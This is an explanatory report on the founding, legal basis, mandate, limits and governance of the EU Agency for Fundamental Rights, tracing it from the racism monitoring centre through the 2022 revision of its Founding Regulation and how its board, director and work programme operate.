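# The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights: its founding, its mandate and how it came to work on AI

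## What the agency is and how it grew out of a racism monitoring centre

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is an EU body in Vienna that researches how far people in the EU enjoy their rights in practice, and advises the EU institutions and member states on what it finds. It began work on 1 March 2007, when it replaced a smaller centre that had dealt only with racism. Its surveys, reports and legal opinions now cover asylum, Roma inclusion, children's rights, data protection and artificial intelligence. According to *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (Molnar, 2026), the agency has about 110 staff and had a budget of roughly €26.6 million for 2025, which puts it among the less well-resourced EU agencies in justice and home affairs.

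"Fundamental rights" is the EU's term for human rights as EU law protects them, such as privacy, equality, free expression and a fair trial. FRA works from the EU's own list of these rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The EU institutions proclaimed the Charter in 2000, but it became legally binding only in December 2009, after FRA was founded.

Three EU institutions come up often in the agency's history. The European Commission proposes EU laws and checks that member states follow them. The Council of the European Union, or the Council, brings together ministers from the national governments and adopts laws, in most fields jointly with the directly elected European Parliament. The heads of state and government meet separately as the European Council, which sets the EU's general direction. The Council of Europe is a larger organisation outside the EU, founded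 in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, which drew up the European Convention on Human Rights. Its court, the European Court of Human Rights, gives judgments that bind states. The EU's own court is the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

### What kind of body it is

*Informatie over het Europees bureau voor de grondrechten* (2007), a memorandum from the agency's launch, described FRA as a body that collects and analyses data and can give advice. FRA cannot decide cases, issue binding rules or fine anyone, and people who believe a government has violated their rights cannot bring complaints to it. The Court of Justice decides whether an EU law is valid and whether a member state has broken EU law.

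FRA's closest equivalent is the national human rights institution, a public body that a state sets up to promote and protect rights at home while staying independent of the government. The United Nations standards for such bodies, the Paris Principles of 1993, allow for several models, and many national institutions do handle complaints. Molnar places FRA between two of the models, the advisory committee and the research institute, and treats it as a supranational counterpart of the national bodies. However, Jan Wouters and Michal Ovádek, whom Molnar cites, think the limits on FRA's mandate make it look more like an ordinary technocratic EU agency.

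The agency can influence what rights mean even though it lacks formal power. *The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the EU’s Digital Regulation* (Pollicino and Monti, 2026) points out that the agency must interpret the case law of two courts as it collects and organises it, and that these interpretations then reach the people who draft EU legislation.

### From the Kahn Commission to a human rights agency

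The agency's origins go back to June 1994, when the European Council set up a consultative commission on racism and xenophobia. It became known as the Kahn Commission after its chair, Jean Kahn, a leader of France's Jewish community. The commission recommended a permanent European centre to observe racism. On 2 June 1997, during the European Year against Racism, the Council created the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia (EUMC) through Regulation (EC) No 1035/97. The centre had its seat in Vienna.

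The EUMC had the narrow job of gathering and analysing data on racism and xenophobia and studying their causes. It was also small, with an annual budget of €8.2 million and a staff of 37, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2005)280-1* (2005).

Meanwhile, academic lawyers including Philip Alston and Joseph Weiler argued in the late 1990s that the EU needed a broader body of its own to monitor human rights, so that it could prevent violations rather than only leave courts to deal with them afterwards. In September 2000, three "wise men" whom EU governments had asked to examine Austria's commitment to European values recommended an EU human rights agency as part of a system for monitoring the conduct of individual member states. Molnar recounts that the Commission did not favour turning the EUMC into a general human rights agency when it discussed reforming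 the centre.

On 13 December 2003 the representatives of the member states, meeting within the European Council, nevertheless agreed to build on the EUMC, extend its mandate to make it a "Human Rights Agency", and keep its seat in Vienna. The reason they gave was the importance of collecting and analysing human rights data to define EU policy.

Molnar calls the announcement "rather surprising" and quotes the lawyer Gabriel Toggenburg, who saw no concerted long-term strategy behind it. The EU had been moving into asylum, borders and policing, where public authorities can do people serious harm, and *The Two Europes of Human Rights* (De Schutter, 2008) connects the EU's search for a more active rights policy with that expansion. This explains why an agency made sense, but not why the leaders decided to create one that December or chose to build it from a racism centre.

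Some campaigners suspected that the agency would be a substitute for action. Bunyan, the editor of the civil liberties group Statewatch, wondered in *Does the EU need a “Fundamental Rights Agency”?* whether the new body would be another "figleaf". He could point out that the Council had still not adopted a common EU law against racism that the Commission had proposed in November 2001.

The Commission opened a public consultation on 25 October 2004. It drew 100 written responses, including ten from member states and almost 60 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and more than 200 people registered for a hearing the following January. Everyone welcomed an agency in principle and wanted it to be independent. They disagreed about its role in Article 7 of the EU Treaty, the procedure against a member state that seriously and persistently breaches the EU's founding values. NGOs wanted the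 agency to have a strong role, while governments were, in the Commission's words, "very prudent".

Before making its proposal, the European Commission compared five designs. Leaving the EUMC as it was would not have given the Charter its due weight. Two designs limited the agency to observing rights, one on a few themes and the other on many. The Commission expected the first to do little for data quality and the second to spread the agency's resources too thinly. The most ambitious design would have let the agency observe and assess rights inside and outside the field of EU policy. The Commission thought it would be very effective but expensive, likely to cause friction with governments, and hard to reconcile with the limits of the Community's powers. It chose the remaining design, an agency that could both observe and assess, in principle on all Charter rights, but only on themes within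 EU law that the institutions would select from time to time.

That became proposal COM(2005)280 of 30 June 2005. The ministers reached political agreement in 2006, and on 15 February 2007 the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 168/2007* (2007). This Founding Regulation, as amended, still governs FRA. It entered into force on 23 February and applied from 1 March, according to the European Parliament's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2007).

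The agency started with a smaller budget than the Commission had proposed. The Commission had planned for 100 staff and a budget rising from €16 million in 2007 to €28 million in 2012 and €29 million in 2013. The budget figures given at the launch rose from €14 million in 2007 to €22 million in 2012. Even without adjusting for inflation, the 2025 budget is below the amount the Commission had proposed for 2013.

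### The legal basis and the handover

The EU can act only where its treaties give it the power to, and no treaty article provided for a human rights agency. The Founding Regulation therefore rests on Article 308 of the Treaty establishing the European Community, the treaty that then governed most of the EU's common policies. Article 308, now Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, applied when action was necessary to attain one of the Community's objectives but the treaty had not provided the powers. The Council could then adopt the measure only by unanimity, on a proposal from the Commission and after consulting the Parliament. Each state has a veto because such a measure goes beyond the specific powers that the states handed over when they ratified the treaty.

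The Commission argued that it could use the clause because ensuring that the Community's own action respects fundamental rights is a general objective of the Community, an agency would further that objective, and the treaty contains no specific power to create one. The first premise is the debatable one, because respect for rights can also be read as a limit on everything the Community does rather than a goal that it may legislate to pursue. In 1996 the Court of Justice had held that the Community could not use the clause to join the European Convention on Human Rights. An advisory agency was a much smaller step, but the Council's own legal service had still written a critical opinion, which the French National Assembly and the Czech Senate both mentioned. *Follow-up to the Third Summit* (Jurgens, 2006), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, called for the opinion's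 publication.

The need for unanimity also shaped the result, since any single government could hold up the text, while the Parliament had only a right to be consulted. The negotiations took more than two years by Molnar's count, and diverging interests led to significant changes to the proposal.

The EUMC ceased to exist when Regulation 1035/97 lapsed on 1 March 2007, and FRA became its legal successor under Article 23 of the Founding Regulation. FRA took on the centre's rights, obligations, debts and agreements. It also had to honour the centre's employment contracts, so the 37 staff moved to the new agency. For the first months, thirty people who already sat on the EUMC's board formed an interim board with a short list of duties, such as adopting the 2007 budget and finding an interim director.

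The work on racism also continued. Until the Council adopted a Multiannual Framework, a five-year list of the agency's themes, FRA had to confine itself to racism, xenophobia and related intolerance. Every framework had to include the same subject. This requirement addressed concerns about the agency's wider remit. Respondents to the consultation had asked for racism to stay at the core of its activities, and the Commission had seen a risk that a broad mandate would dilute the old one. According to the launch memorandum, FRA was expected to be fully operational by the end of 2007, but its first director did not take office until June 2008.

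### The dispute with the Council of Europe

The strongest opposition came from the Council of Europe. Its secretary general, Terry Davis, said of the planned agency in 2005, "I cannot understand what it is going to do." Crosbie (2007) quoted the remark in a newspaper report on tensions that were still growing after the launch. The fullest statements of the objections are the March 2005 resolution of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, *Plans to set up a Fundamental Rights Agency of the European Union* (2005), and a report a year later by Erik Jurgens, a Dutch member of the Assembly.

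The argument started from the fact that every EU member state also belongs to the Council of Europe, which already supervised all of them through its court, its committees on torture, social rights and national minorities, its anti-racism commission and its Commissioner for Human Rights. This supervision also covered states when they were applying EU law, so a new agency that looked at the same governments would often repeat work the Council of Europe had already done.

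The Assembly argued that repetition could do harm, because two bodies might apply different standards to the same facts. A government under criticism could then rely on whichever body had criticised it less, which Jurgens called "forum shopping". This would weaken the authority of both bodies and, with it, the protection of the individual.

In 2005 the EU had 25 members and the Council of Europe had 46. The Assembly also feared that a separate human rights body for the EU states would create a new dividing line in Europe, in the one area where common standards were supposed to unite it. It added that paying twice for the same work would waste taxpayers' money.

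Even so, the Assembly did not reject an agency outright. It said that one could help if it filled a real gap. Jurgens said the gap was that the EU's own institutions were the only public authorities operating in Council of Europe states that the Strasbourg court could not judge. On this view, FRA should focus mainly on those institutions and leave national governments alone.

National parliaments took up the objection. Jurgens listed serious reservations in the Czech, French, German, Dutch and British parliaments, and joint reservations from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. According to the House of Commons' *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights*, the Commons committee that examined EU proposals had warned of duplication and had objected to using the Charter to settle the agency's powers. Replying for the British government in *Select Committee on European Union Thirty-Seventh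 Report*, Baroness Ashton agreed with a House of Lords committee that poorly defined tasks could lead to "wasteful duplication" and that the agency should not become a mere "post box" for data.

Those two fears were hard to address together. De Schutter, in *Towards a proactive EU policy on fundamental rights*, observed that civil society organisations mostly expected the agency's monitoring to mean following what member states did and judging it. That kind of monitoring would have overlapped most with Strasbourg's work. An agency that only compiled figures would have competed with nobody, but few people would have seen much point in it.

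The Commission's 2005 proposal had made the quarrel worse. In its earlier consultation paper, the Commission had suggested limiting the agency to EU territory and warned that a role under Article 7 would risk duplication. But the proposal allowed the Commission to ask the agency for information on certain countries outside the EU, and the Council to draw on the agency's expertise in an Article 7 procedure. Jurgens complained that the Commission had abandoned a model that the Assembly would have had little objection to.

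The final text gave the critics much of what they wanted. It removed the power to request information on outside countries, although candidate countries and some Balkan states could take part in the agency's work. The Article 7 role was reduced to a declaration that the Council might seek the agency's help if it found this useful. Article 9 of the Founding Regulation obliges FRA to coordinate its activities with those of the Council of Europe, particularly when drawing up its annual programme. It also required the Community to conclude a cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe, which it did in 2008, and gave the Council of Europe the right to appoint an independent person with limited voting rights to FRA's Management Board. FRA must also take account of the findings of the Council of Europe's monitoring bodies. The Assembly had asked for arrangements of this kind in 2005, citing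 the EUMC's rules as a precedent.

The Assembly did not get everything it wanted. It had asked for FRA to address its reports only to the EU institutions, but FRA may also advise member states when they implement EU law. Jurgens had urged the governments to wait until it was clear whether the Charter would become binding and the EU would join the Convention, but they did not.

The objection about forum shopping holds only if two bodies judge the same government. FRA hears no complaints and in principle issues no reports on single countries, but its comparative reports do name states and describe their failings, so conflicting assessments remain possible. FRA also advises the EU institutions, which, as Molnar notes, the Council of Europe has no competence to do.

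The committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe softened its position over time. The Assembly's report, written after the 2008 agreement, found that the two organisations used different tools even where their subjects overlapped, and that FRA's data could complement the Council of Europe's monitoring. It still saw a risk of duplication in principle, and of confusion over how to interpret human rights standards in states that belong to both the EU and the Council of Europe. Molnar viewed the relationship more favourably in 2026, writing that it had "nicely evolved" into a balance in which each organisation does what the other cannot.

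## What the mandate allows and what it rules out

The Founding Regulation sets out FRA's mandate in three articles. Article 2 states the agency's objective, Article 3 sets its scope (the subjects and authorities it may deal with), and Article 4 lists its tasks. Much of the present wording comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/555* (2022), which revised the Founding Regulation.

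FRA's objective is to give EU bodies and member states assistance and expertise so that they fully respect fundamental rights when they act or make plans. It therefore works mainly for public authorities, and individuals benefit mostly when those authorities use its advice.

FRA's mandate covers only matters within the EU's competences. FRA deals with a member state's conduct only when that state is implementing Union law, so purely domestic matters are outside its mandate, however serious the rights problem. The Charter binds member states under the same condition. A government clearly implements Union law when it applies an EU regulation or passes a national law to carry out an EU directive, but other conduct can also qualify. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that Sweden was implementing Union law when it prosecuted a fisherman over false VAT returns, because EU law obliges member states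 to collect VAT and act against fraud.

Article 4(1), which the Council of the European Union drew up in 2007 and barely altered in 2022, contains eight tasks. FRA must:

- (a) collect, analyse and disseminate objective, reliable and comparable data, including research and monitoring results that governments, EU bodies, NGOs and the Council of Europe pass on to it;
- (b) develop methods and standards that make data from different countries easier to compare;
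- (c) carry out or encourage scientific research, surveys and preparatory studies, some of them at the request of the Parliament, the Council or the Commission;
- (d) formulate and publish conclusions and opinions on specific topics, on its own initiative or at the request of one of those three institutions;
- (e) publish an annual report on fundamental rights, with examples of good practice;
- (f) publish thematic reports based on its research;
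- (g) publish an annual report on its own activities;
- (h) develop a communication strategy and promote dialogue with civil society, to raise public awareness of rights.

Most of these tasks concern information, but in its opinions FRA can also tell an institution or a government what it ought to do. Gamarra (2022) points out in *Innovaciones del mandato de la Agencia de los Derechos Fundamentales* that even the information tasks involve some judgement. The agency has no supervisory function in the strict sense, but she finds it hard to separate supplying data from supervising compliance, and thinks FRA has indirectly come to exercise a form of control. For example, if a survey shows that the police in one country stop members of a minority far more often than other people, the government concerned will read it as criticism.

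### What FRA may not do

FRA may inform the public about ways to enforce their rights, but recital 15 of the Founding Regulation (recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law) rules out its dealing with individual complaints. The 1,006 queries from the public that FRA handled in 2024 still included individual human rights complaints, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2026).

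Article 4(2) forbids FRA to rule, in its reports or opinions, on the legality of EU acts or on whether member states have breached the treaties, which are matters for the Court of Justice. FRA may report, for example, that asylum seekers in some country spend months in detention without seeing a lawyer, but not that the country has breached the treaties.

The same paragraph lets FRA publish comments on a Commission proposal, or on a position that an institution takes during the legislative procedure, only if "the respective institution" has requested them. Read strictly, this could mean that only the Commission may request comments on a Commission proposal. In practice, the rule has been looser. In 2011, for example, the Parliament asked FRA for an opinion on a Commission proposal about police use of airline passenger records.

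Some hypothetical cases show how these rules apply.

If the Commission proposes a law on cameras in workplaces and no institution asks FRA about it, FRA cannot publish an opinion on the bill. It can still publish research and conclusions on workplace surveillance, which members of the Parliament can quote in the debate.

If a woman loses her housing benefit because an algorithm marked her file as suspicious, FRA cannot examine her case or make the authority reconsider. She has to go to a national court or a body such as the data protection authority. FRA could, however, study such systems in several countries, because EU data protection law governs how authorities use claimants' data even where the benefit itself is a national matter.

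FRA has no role when a national measure has no link to EU law. For example, if a national parliament changes the rules for municipal cemeteries in a way that offends a religious minority, and the change has no such link, the minority must rely on the national courts and eventually the European Court of Human Rights. The law could fall within FRA's scope if, for instance, it treated citizens of other EU countries less favourably.

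If an EU military mission abroad used software to pick out suspicious vehicles, FRA could not assess the software or how the soldiers used it. Such missions belong to the common foreign and security policy, the field in which EU governments coordinate diplomacy, sanctions and military operations, and Article 3 excludes that field from FRA's mandate. FRA could still train the mission's staff on fundamental rights, because recital 4 of the 2022 revision still allows it to give EU bodies that kind of help.

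### Advice on the returns bill

In 2025 the EU was preparing a common system for returning migrants who have no right to stay, and FRA advised on it at two stages. Before the Commission published its bill, FRA issued a legal analysis of "return hubs", centres outside the EU to which member states would send these migrants. It could do this without a request because there was no bill yet. Later the Council Presidency, the member state chairing the Council for six months, asked for FRA's input. FRA flagged provisions that might conflict with primary EU law (the treaties and the Charter), particularly on immigration detention and children.

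In its summary of the year, FRA reports that the Commission's bill reflected several of the risks identified in the first paper, which the agency had written without a request. It mentions no such effect for the advice it was asked to give. This is the agency's own account, and the Commission may have noticed some of those risks on its own. However, the first paper came while the Commission was free to change its draft, and the requested advice came after governments had begun negotiating a text.

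The request also shows that the ban on judging legality begins only once legislators adopt a bill. Until then, there is no act that the Court of Justice could annul, so FRA may warn that the bill conflicts with the Charter. After adoption, FRA can study the act's effects on people but must leave its validity to the Court.

### The dispute over policing and criminal justice

In 2007 FRA's remit covered only Community law. Police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters, such as joint investigations and the surrender of suspects between countries, came under a separate part of the EU Treaty, where governments kept tighter control. Recital 32 of the Founding Regulation left open whether FRA's remit might later extend to these areas.

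The Treaty of Lisbon abolished that separate part in December 2009, which removed most of the legal reason for keeping FRA out. But the Council still set the agency's themes through the Multiannual Framework, and the framework for 2013–2017 excluded judicial cooperation in criminal matters. In July 2016 the Commission proposed removing the exclusion for 2018–2022 and adding police cooperation, according to the European Parliament's *Multiannual framework for the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights for 2018-2022* (2016).

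The Council left both out. In December 2017 twelve of the 28 governments expressed regret in a declaration attached to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision establishing a Multiannual Framework* (2017). They were Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia and Sweden. The twelve argued that these areas belong in the agency's regular work because they are particularly sensitive for fundamental rights. But the Council had to act unanimously, so a single opponent could block the change. Gamarra attributes the resistance to the political sensitivity of the subject, which is plausible, since governments regard policing and punishment as close to the core of state power.

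FRA already did some work on police and judicial cooperation, but it could not start its own projects on the subject. Article 5(3) of the Founding Regulation allowed it to answer requests from the Parliament, the Council or the Commission on subjects outside its themes, if it had the money and staff. The twelve governments pointed out that FRA was already active on policing and criminal justice in this way. Its regular themes also included related subjects such as access to justice, victims of crime and data protection.

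The arrangement did not fit the text very well, because Article 5(3) lifted only the limit on themes, while Article 3 still confined FRA to Community law. The governments that relied on Article 5(3) seem to have assumed that, after Lisbon, the old wording of Article 3 no longer completely excluded criminal justice.

The 2022 revision brought both areas within FRA's scope. In *FRA's Amended Regulation into Force*, Riehle counts own-initiative work on them among the revision's key novelties. A recent example is FRA's *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (2026), which presents a report on the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for the police and criminal justice authorities. FRA found that police, prosecutors and data protection authorities need clearer guidance, more training and more resources to apply the directive.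 Data protection was already a permitted theme before 2022, so FRA might have been able to do part of this study under the old rules.

### What the 2022 revision changed

The Commission proposed the revision on 5 June 2020, more than ten years after the Lisbon Treaty. Gamarra attributes the delay partly to the reluctance over criminal justice and partly to the economic and refugee crises, which left governments with more urgent things to do.

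The legal basis was the same clause as in 2007, renumbered Article 352, but using it now required the European Parliament's consent. The Parliament could therefore reject the final text but not amend it. National officials discussed the proposal in informal video meetings and confirmed a compromise on 12 May 2021, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 168/2007* (2021). The Parliament consented on 6 July 2021 by 546 votes to 69, with 79 abstentions. The Council adopted the regulation on 5 April 2022, and it entered into force on 27 April.

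The main change to FRA's scope was that "Union" law replaced "Community" law. This brought in policing and criminal justice, but it would also have brought in foreign and security policy, which is also part of Union law. The Council therefore kept that policy outside FRA's scope by explicitly excluding anything the EU or its member states do in relation to it or within its framework.

FRA may still share its expertise with those who conduct EU foreign policy. According to FRA's *Single Programming Document*, its plan for 2026–2028, the EU's diplomatic service may ask the agency to present its findings and methods outside the EU, for example in human rights dialogues with other countries. The revision also abolished the Multiannual Framework and changed the rules on FRA's boards and Director.

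The revised Article 4 gave FRA no new power and left the rule on bills unchanged. Apart from updating terms, the Council added only a duty to consult FRA's Scientific Committee on the annual fundamental rights report and a deadline of 15 June for the annual reports. This is consistent with recital 2 of the revision, which describes its purpose as adapting the scope and improving governance "without changing the objective and the tasks of the Agency". FRA, however, announced that the revised regulation "strengthens the Agency's mandate".

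The announcement is fair if it means that FRA can now do the same things in more fields, which is a real gain for an agency that previously had to wait for requests on policing. But governments don't have to give FRA's advice any more attention than before. Élise Barbé, then chair of the Management Board, described the change more exactly in the same announcement. She welcomed the revision for "making explicit" that the scope includes police and judicial cooperation, and added that the board had asked for this several times.

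### What the Parliament wanted

On 20 May 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the proposal by 529 votes to 145, with 17 abstentions. Parliament called the proposal a step forward but asked for much more. National officials had confirmed their compromise eight days earlier, so the resolution was unlikely to change it. Gamarra finds no substantial difference between the Commission's proposal and the final regulation.

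The Parliament did see some of its wishes fulfilled, such as the inclusion of criminal justice and the end of the five-year framework. Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records, summarises the demands in the resolution. Those that the Council did not meet include:

- bringing foreign and security policy within FRA's scope;
- opening the agency to more non-EU countries, such as the United Kingdom and Norway's group, the European Free Trade Association;
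- giving FRA a role in Article 7 proceedings, in the Commission's annual rule of law report and in the system that protects the EU budget against breaches of the rule of law;
- allowing it to assess individual countries;
- allowing it to give opinions on bills on its own initiative.

Some members wanted to go even further. One amendment tabled in committee would have let FRA receive and investigate complaints, making it a different kind of body. Parltrack's summary of the adopted resolution does not include this proposal.

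FRA has since taken on part of the rule of law role in practice. In 2025 the responsible Commissioner asked it to contribute to the annual report, and FRA supplied evidence on subjects including racism in policing, border procedures and the space for civil society. But this role depends on an invitation that the Commission is free not to repeat.

The demand about bills is harder to judge because there are good reasons on both sides. Under the current rule, the institutions that write a law decide whether FRA may comment on it. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council can each ask it to, so a controversial bill has a fair chance of prompting a request. A request is less likely when all three support a bill, even if it seriously affects a minority with little political influence. FRA may no longer address a law's legality after adoption, so the rule can prevent it from giving a warning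 when one would be most useful.

However, recital 13 of the Founding Regulation requires FRA to give its opinions without interfering in the legislative procedure. An agency that chose which bills to criticise would be taking part in political negotiations, and people might take its silence on other bills as approval. Waiting for a request also ensures that at least one institution wants the advice.

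FRA's limited resources are also a practical objection, but a weaker one than they seem, because a right to comment would not oblige the agency to comment on everything. In its plan for 2026–2028, FRA sees a high risk that requests for opinions and studies will outgrow its resources, and its authorised staffing has stayed at the 2017 level. For now the agency is working within the rule, and in its draft budget estimate for 2026 it planned to build up its capacity to answer requests about new legislative proposals.

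The return hubs paper suggests that the rule restrains FRA less than its wording implies, if the agency knows a bill is coming. The rule matters most when a bill arrives without warning or the institutions add something late in the negotiations, because FRA then cannot publish on the subject beforehand.

### The next evaluation

Under Article 30 of the amended regulation, the Commission must order an evaluation of FRA by 28 April 2027 and every five years after that. The evaluators will examine the agency's impact, effectiveness, efficiency and working practices. The deadline applies to ordering the evaluation, so the results may come considerably later.

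Every second evaluation must also assess FRA's results against its objectives, mandate and tasks, and may consider whether the mandate needs to change and what that would cost. Counting from 2027, the first such review is due in 2032. The Management Board can raise the subject sooner, because its recommendations on any evaluation may include changes to the "scope of [FRA's] mission". The Commission must publish those recommendations and report on them to the Parliament and the Council.

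By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had begun the evaluation. In 2025 an external consortium completed an assessment of FRA's strategic plan for 2023–2028, but that is separate from the Article 30 procedure. If the evaluators or the board recommend a wider mandate, any amendment under Article 352 will again need the agreement of every government in the Council.

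## Who runs the agency and who chooses its subjects

FRA reports on how EU institutions and national governments respect people's rights, and those institutions and governments also choose its leaders and fund its work. Article 16 of the Founding Regulation nevertheless requires the agency to work "in complete independence". According to recital 20, this means independence from both the Community institutions and the member states' governments.

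FRA is independent in practice if it can choose what to study and publish what it finds, and the authorities it advises cannot give it orders or punish it for doing so. This depends on who can appoint and remove its leaders, who decides its work programme and who controls its budget.

### The Management Board

The Management Board takes FRA's main decisions. It adopts the work programme, the budget and the annual reports, and it appoints the Director. The board has 30 members. Each of the 27 member states appoints one independent person, the Council of Europe appoints another, and the Commission has two representatives. Albania, North Macedonia and Serbia, which are candidates for EU membership, send observers who cannot vote.

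The person a state appoints to the board must know fundamental rights well, have management experience and hold a senior position in an independent national human rights institution or another public or private organisation. For example, Jim Clarken of Ireland, who was still chairing the board in May 2026, has also been a member of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, according to FRA. Aristoteles Constantinides of Cyprus became Chairperson on 25 October 2026 for two and a half years (FRA, 2026). The Vice-Chairperson is Astrid Kjeldgaard-Pedersen of Denmark (FRA, *Management Board*).

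Board members serve five years, and a government cannot recall its appointee during that time. A member who is no longer independent must resign. If the member does not, the board can declare the loss of independence on a proposal from the Commission or one third of the board's members.

Ordinary decisions need a majority of all members, which is 16 of 30. The most important ones, including the work programme, the budget and the choice of Director, need two thirds, or 20 votes. Because the threshold is based on all members and not just those present, any 11 can block a work programme by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The Commission and the Council of Europe have only three seats between them, so they cannot block one on their own.

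The Council of Europe's appointee may vote only on the work programmes, the annual reports, and the appointment or removal of Scientific Committee members. These are the decisions that most affect whether FRA repeats the Council of Europe's work. Only 29 people can vote on the budget and the Director, but a two-thirds majority still requires 20 votes.

An Executive Board of five prepares the full board's decisions and scrutinises budget and staff matters. It reviews the draft programme and budget before the full board votes on them. Its members are the Chairperson, the Vice-Chairperson, two other state appointees and one of the Commission's representatives. The Commission has more weight here than on the full board, with one vote in five instead of two in 30. The Council of Europe's appointee may attend and vote on the same subjects as in the full board. In urgent cases the Executive Board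 can take provisional decisions, including on the budget.

### The Director

The Director manages the agency, drafts its programme and is responsible for its publications. Sirpa Rautio has held the post since March 2024, according to FRA's *Director* page. She previously ran Finland's national human rights institution and chaired FRA's Management Board from 2017 to 2020.

The Commission advertises the post of director and draws up a shortlist. The candidates then answer questions from the Council and a committee of the Parliament, and both institutions rank them. The Management Board makes the final choice and must consider the rankings but does not have to follow them.

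When the director's post was last filled, the Parliament's civil liberties committee backed Grimheden in October 2023 by 31 votes to 15, with five abstentions (Seynaeve, *Jonas Grimheden MEPs’ favourite candidate to head EU Agency for Fundamental Rights*). He was then head of fundamental rights at Frontex, the EU's border agency, and had earlier worked for FRA for 15 years. In December the board appointed Rautio instead (FRA, 2023). The board can therefore pass over the committee's favourite, but it must choose from the Commission's shortlist.

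The Commission also has a say in whether a Director stays. The first term lasts five years, and the board can extend it once, but only if the Commission proposes the extension after evaluating the Director's performance. Rautio's first term runs until early 2029. A Director who wants a second term has a reason to avoid angering the Commission, whose bills and policies FRA may have to criticise. The Commission can propose a Director's dismissal on its own, but the board decides.

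### The Scientific Committee

Article 14 makes the Scientific Committee the "guarantor of the scientific quality" of FRA's work. Its 11 independent members serve a single five-year term. The Management Board appoints them after an open call for applications and after consulting the Parliament's responsible committee. Nobody may sit on both the Management Board and the Scientific Committee. The current term runs from 4 June 2023 to 3 June 2028, according to FRA's *Scientific Committee*.

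The Director must involve the Scientific Committee as early as appropriate in seven of FRA's eight tasks, including its surveys, thematic reports and opinions. The exception is the annual report on the agency's own activities. The committee must also be able to comment on the draft programme, the annual fundamental rights report and the agency's rules of procedure before the board adopts them. At one meeting in September 2025, the members finished reviewing seven reports, according to FRA's *Scientific Committee elects new Chair and Vice-Chair*.

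The committee takes positions by a two-thirds majority, which means eight votes if all 11 members take part. The Founding Regulation gives the committee no express power to stop a report. Its influence comes from being involved early and from the embarrassment FRA would face if it published something rejected by the body that guarantees its scientific quality.

In 2022 the Council of the European Union gave the committee the job of advising on research methodology and required its members to be competent in that field. This matters because much of FRA's evidence comes from surveys of hard-to-reach groups, such as Roma or recent immigrants. If researchers find respondents mainly through campaign groups, for example, the survey may overstate how many people know their rights. But the specialisms that FRA (2023) listed when it introduced the current committee were mostly legal and did not include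 statistics or survey research, though some members may still have these skills.

The 2022 revision also changed several rules on how long people serve and how they can be replaced:

| Rule | 2007 | Since April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointment of board members | Not possible | One more term, but not directly after the first |
| Extension of the Director's term | Once, for up to three years, and only if the agency's duties and requirements justify it | Once, for up to five years |
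| Who can propose the Director's dismissal | One third of the board, or the Commission | Two thirds of the board, or the Commission |
| Replacement of a Scientific Committee member | New selection procedure | Next available person on a reserve list |

The revised dismissal rule better protects the Director from a hostile minority on the board. Previously, 10 of the 30 members could force a vote on dismissal. Now 20 must support the proposal, the same number needed to dismiss the Director. The revision also introduced grounds for dismissal: misconduct, unsatisfactory performance, and recurring or serious irregularities. "Unsatisfactory performance" still leaves considerable room for interpretation.

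The longer extension lets an experienced Director stay for ten years instead of eight, which the Council justified by the small number of suitable candidates. It also affects independence, though less obviously, because a Director who wants to stay has more to gain from the Commission's proposal to extend the term.

The reserve list is mainly a practical improvement, because members sometimes leave early. Colin Harvey replaced Adam Bodnar in December 2023, according to FRA's *Scientific Committee met with the new Director*. FRA also reported that Nicola Jägers joined in May 2025 after Janneke Gerards resigned.

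### Who sets the agenda

Until 2022, the Council set FRA's themes in the Multiannual Framework, on a proposal from the Commission and after consulting the Parliament. The Commission had to consult FRA's Management Board before making its proposal, but the board had no vote on the result. Each year the board adopted a work programme within the Council's themes. Recital 11 of the Founding Regulation described the framework as politically significant and as a limit on the agency's work.

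In 2017 FRA replaced its annual work programme with a programming document, which EU financial rules required of all such agencies, according to FRA's *Work Programme*. It combines a plan for several years with detailed projects for the coming year. The Council concluded that this made the Multiannual Framework redundant and abolished it in the 2022 revision. The procedure now has four steps:

1. The Director writes a draft and the Management Board endorses it.
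2. By 31 January, the Director sends the draft to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission, the Scientific Committee and the national liaison officers, who are the government officials that act as FRA's contacts in each member state.
3. A Council working party discusses the multiannual part, and the Commission, the member states and the Scientific Committee can give opinions.
4. The Director submits the draft to the Management Board again in light of these comments, and the board adopts it with at least 20 votes.

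None of those consulted has a veto. Under Recital 7 of the 2022 revision, FRA should "draw inspiration" from the comments while remaining fully independent. The Parliament also receives the draft, but Article 5a does not require the Director to consider its views. NGOs and other members of FRA's civil society network, the Fundamental Rights Platform, may make suggestions to the board.

The cycle takes about a year, so FRA works on two programmes at once. The agenda for the board's meeting on 11 and 12 December 2025 included both the final programme for 2026–2028 and the first draft for 2027–2029 (FRA, 2025). FRA's *Register of documents* lists the decision adopting the 2026–2028 programme. The Council's working party on fundamental rights had this programme before it on 24 February 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026-2028 Single Programming Document of the Fundamental Rights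 Agency (FRA)* (2026). By then governments could influence only amendments or later programmes. Amendments are common, and the 2023–2025 programme had four.

The new procedure gives FRA much more freedom. Under the old framework, one government's veto could keep a theme out for five years. A government can now object to a project, but to block the programme it needs at least ten other votes on the board, whose members are supposed to be independent.

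The EU institutions still choose some of FRA's subjects. They can request studies and opinions outside the programme, and they write tasks for FRA into other laws. In its programme for 2026–2028, FRA counts 33 recent regulations, directives, decisions and recommendations that require, assign or suggest work for it. For example, it sits on two boards that advise on the rules for screening travellers in EU visa and travel databases. The Commission also regularly asks for large surveys, including on Roma, Jewish communities and LGBTIQ people.

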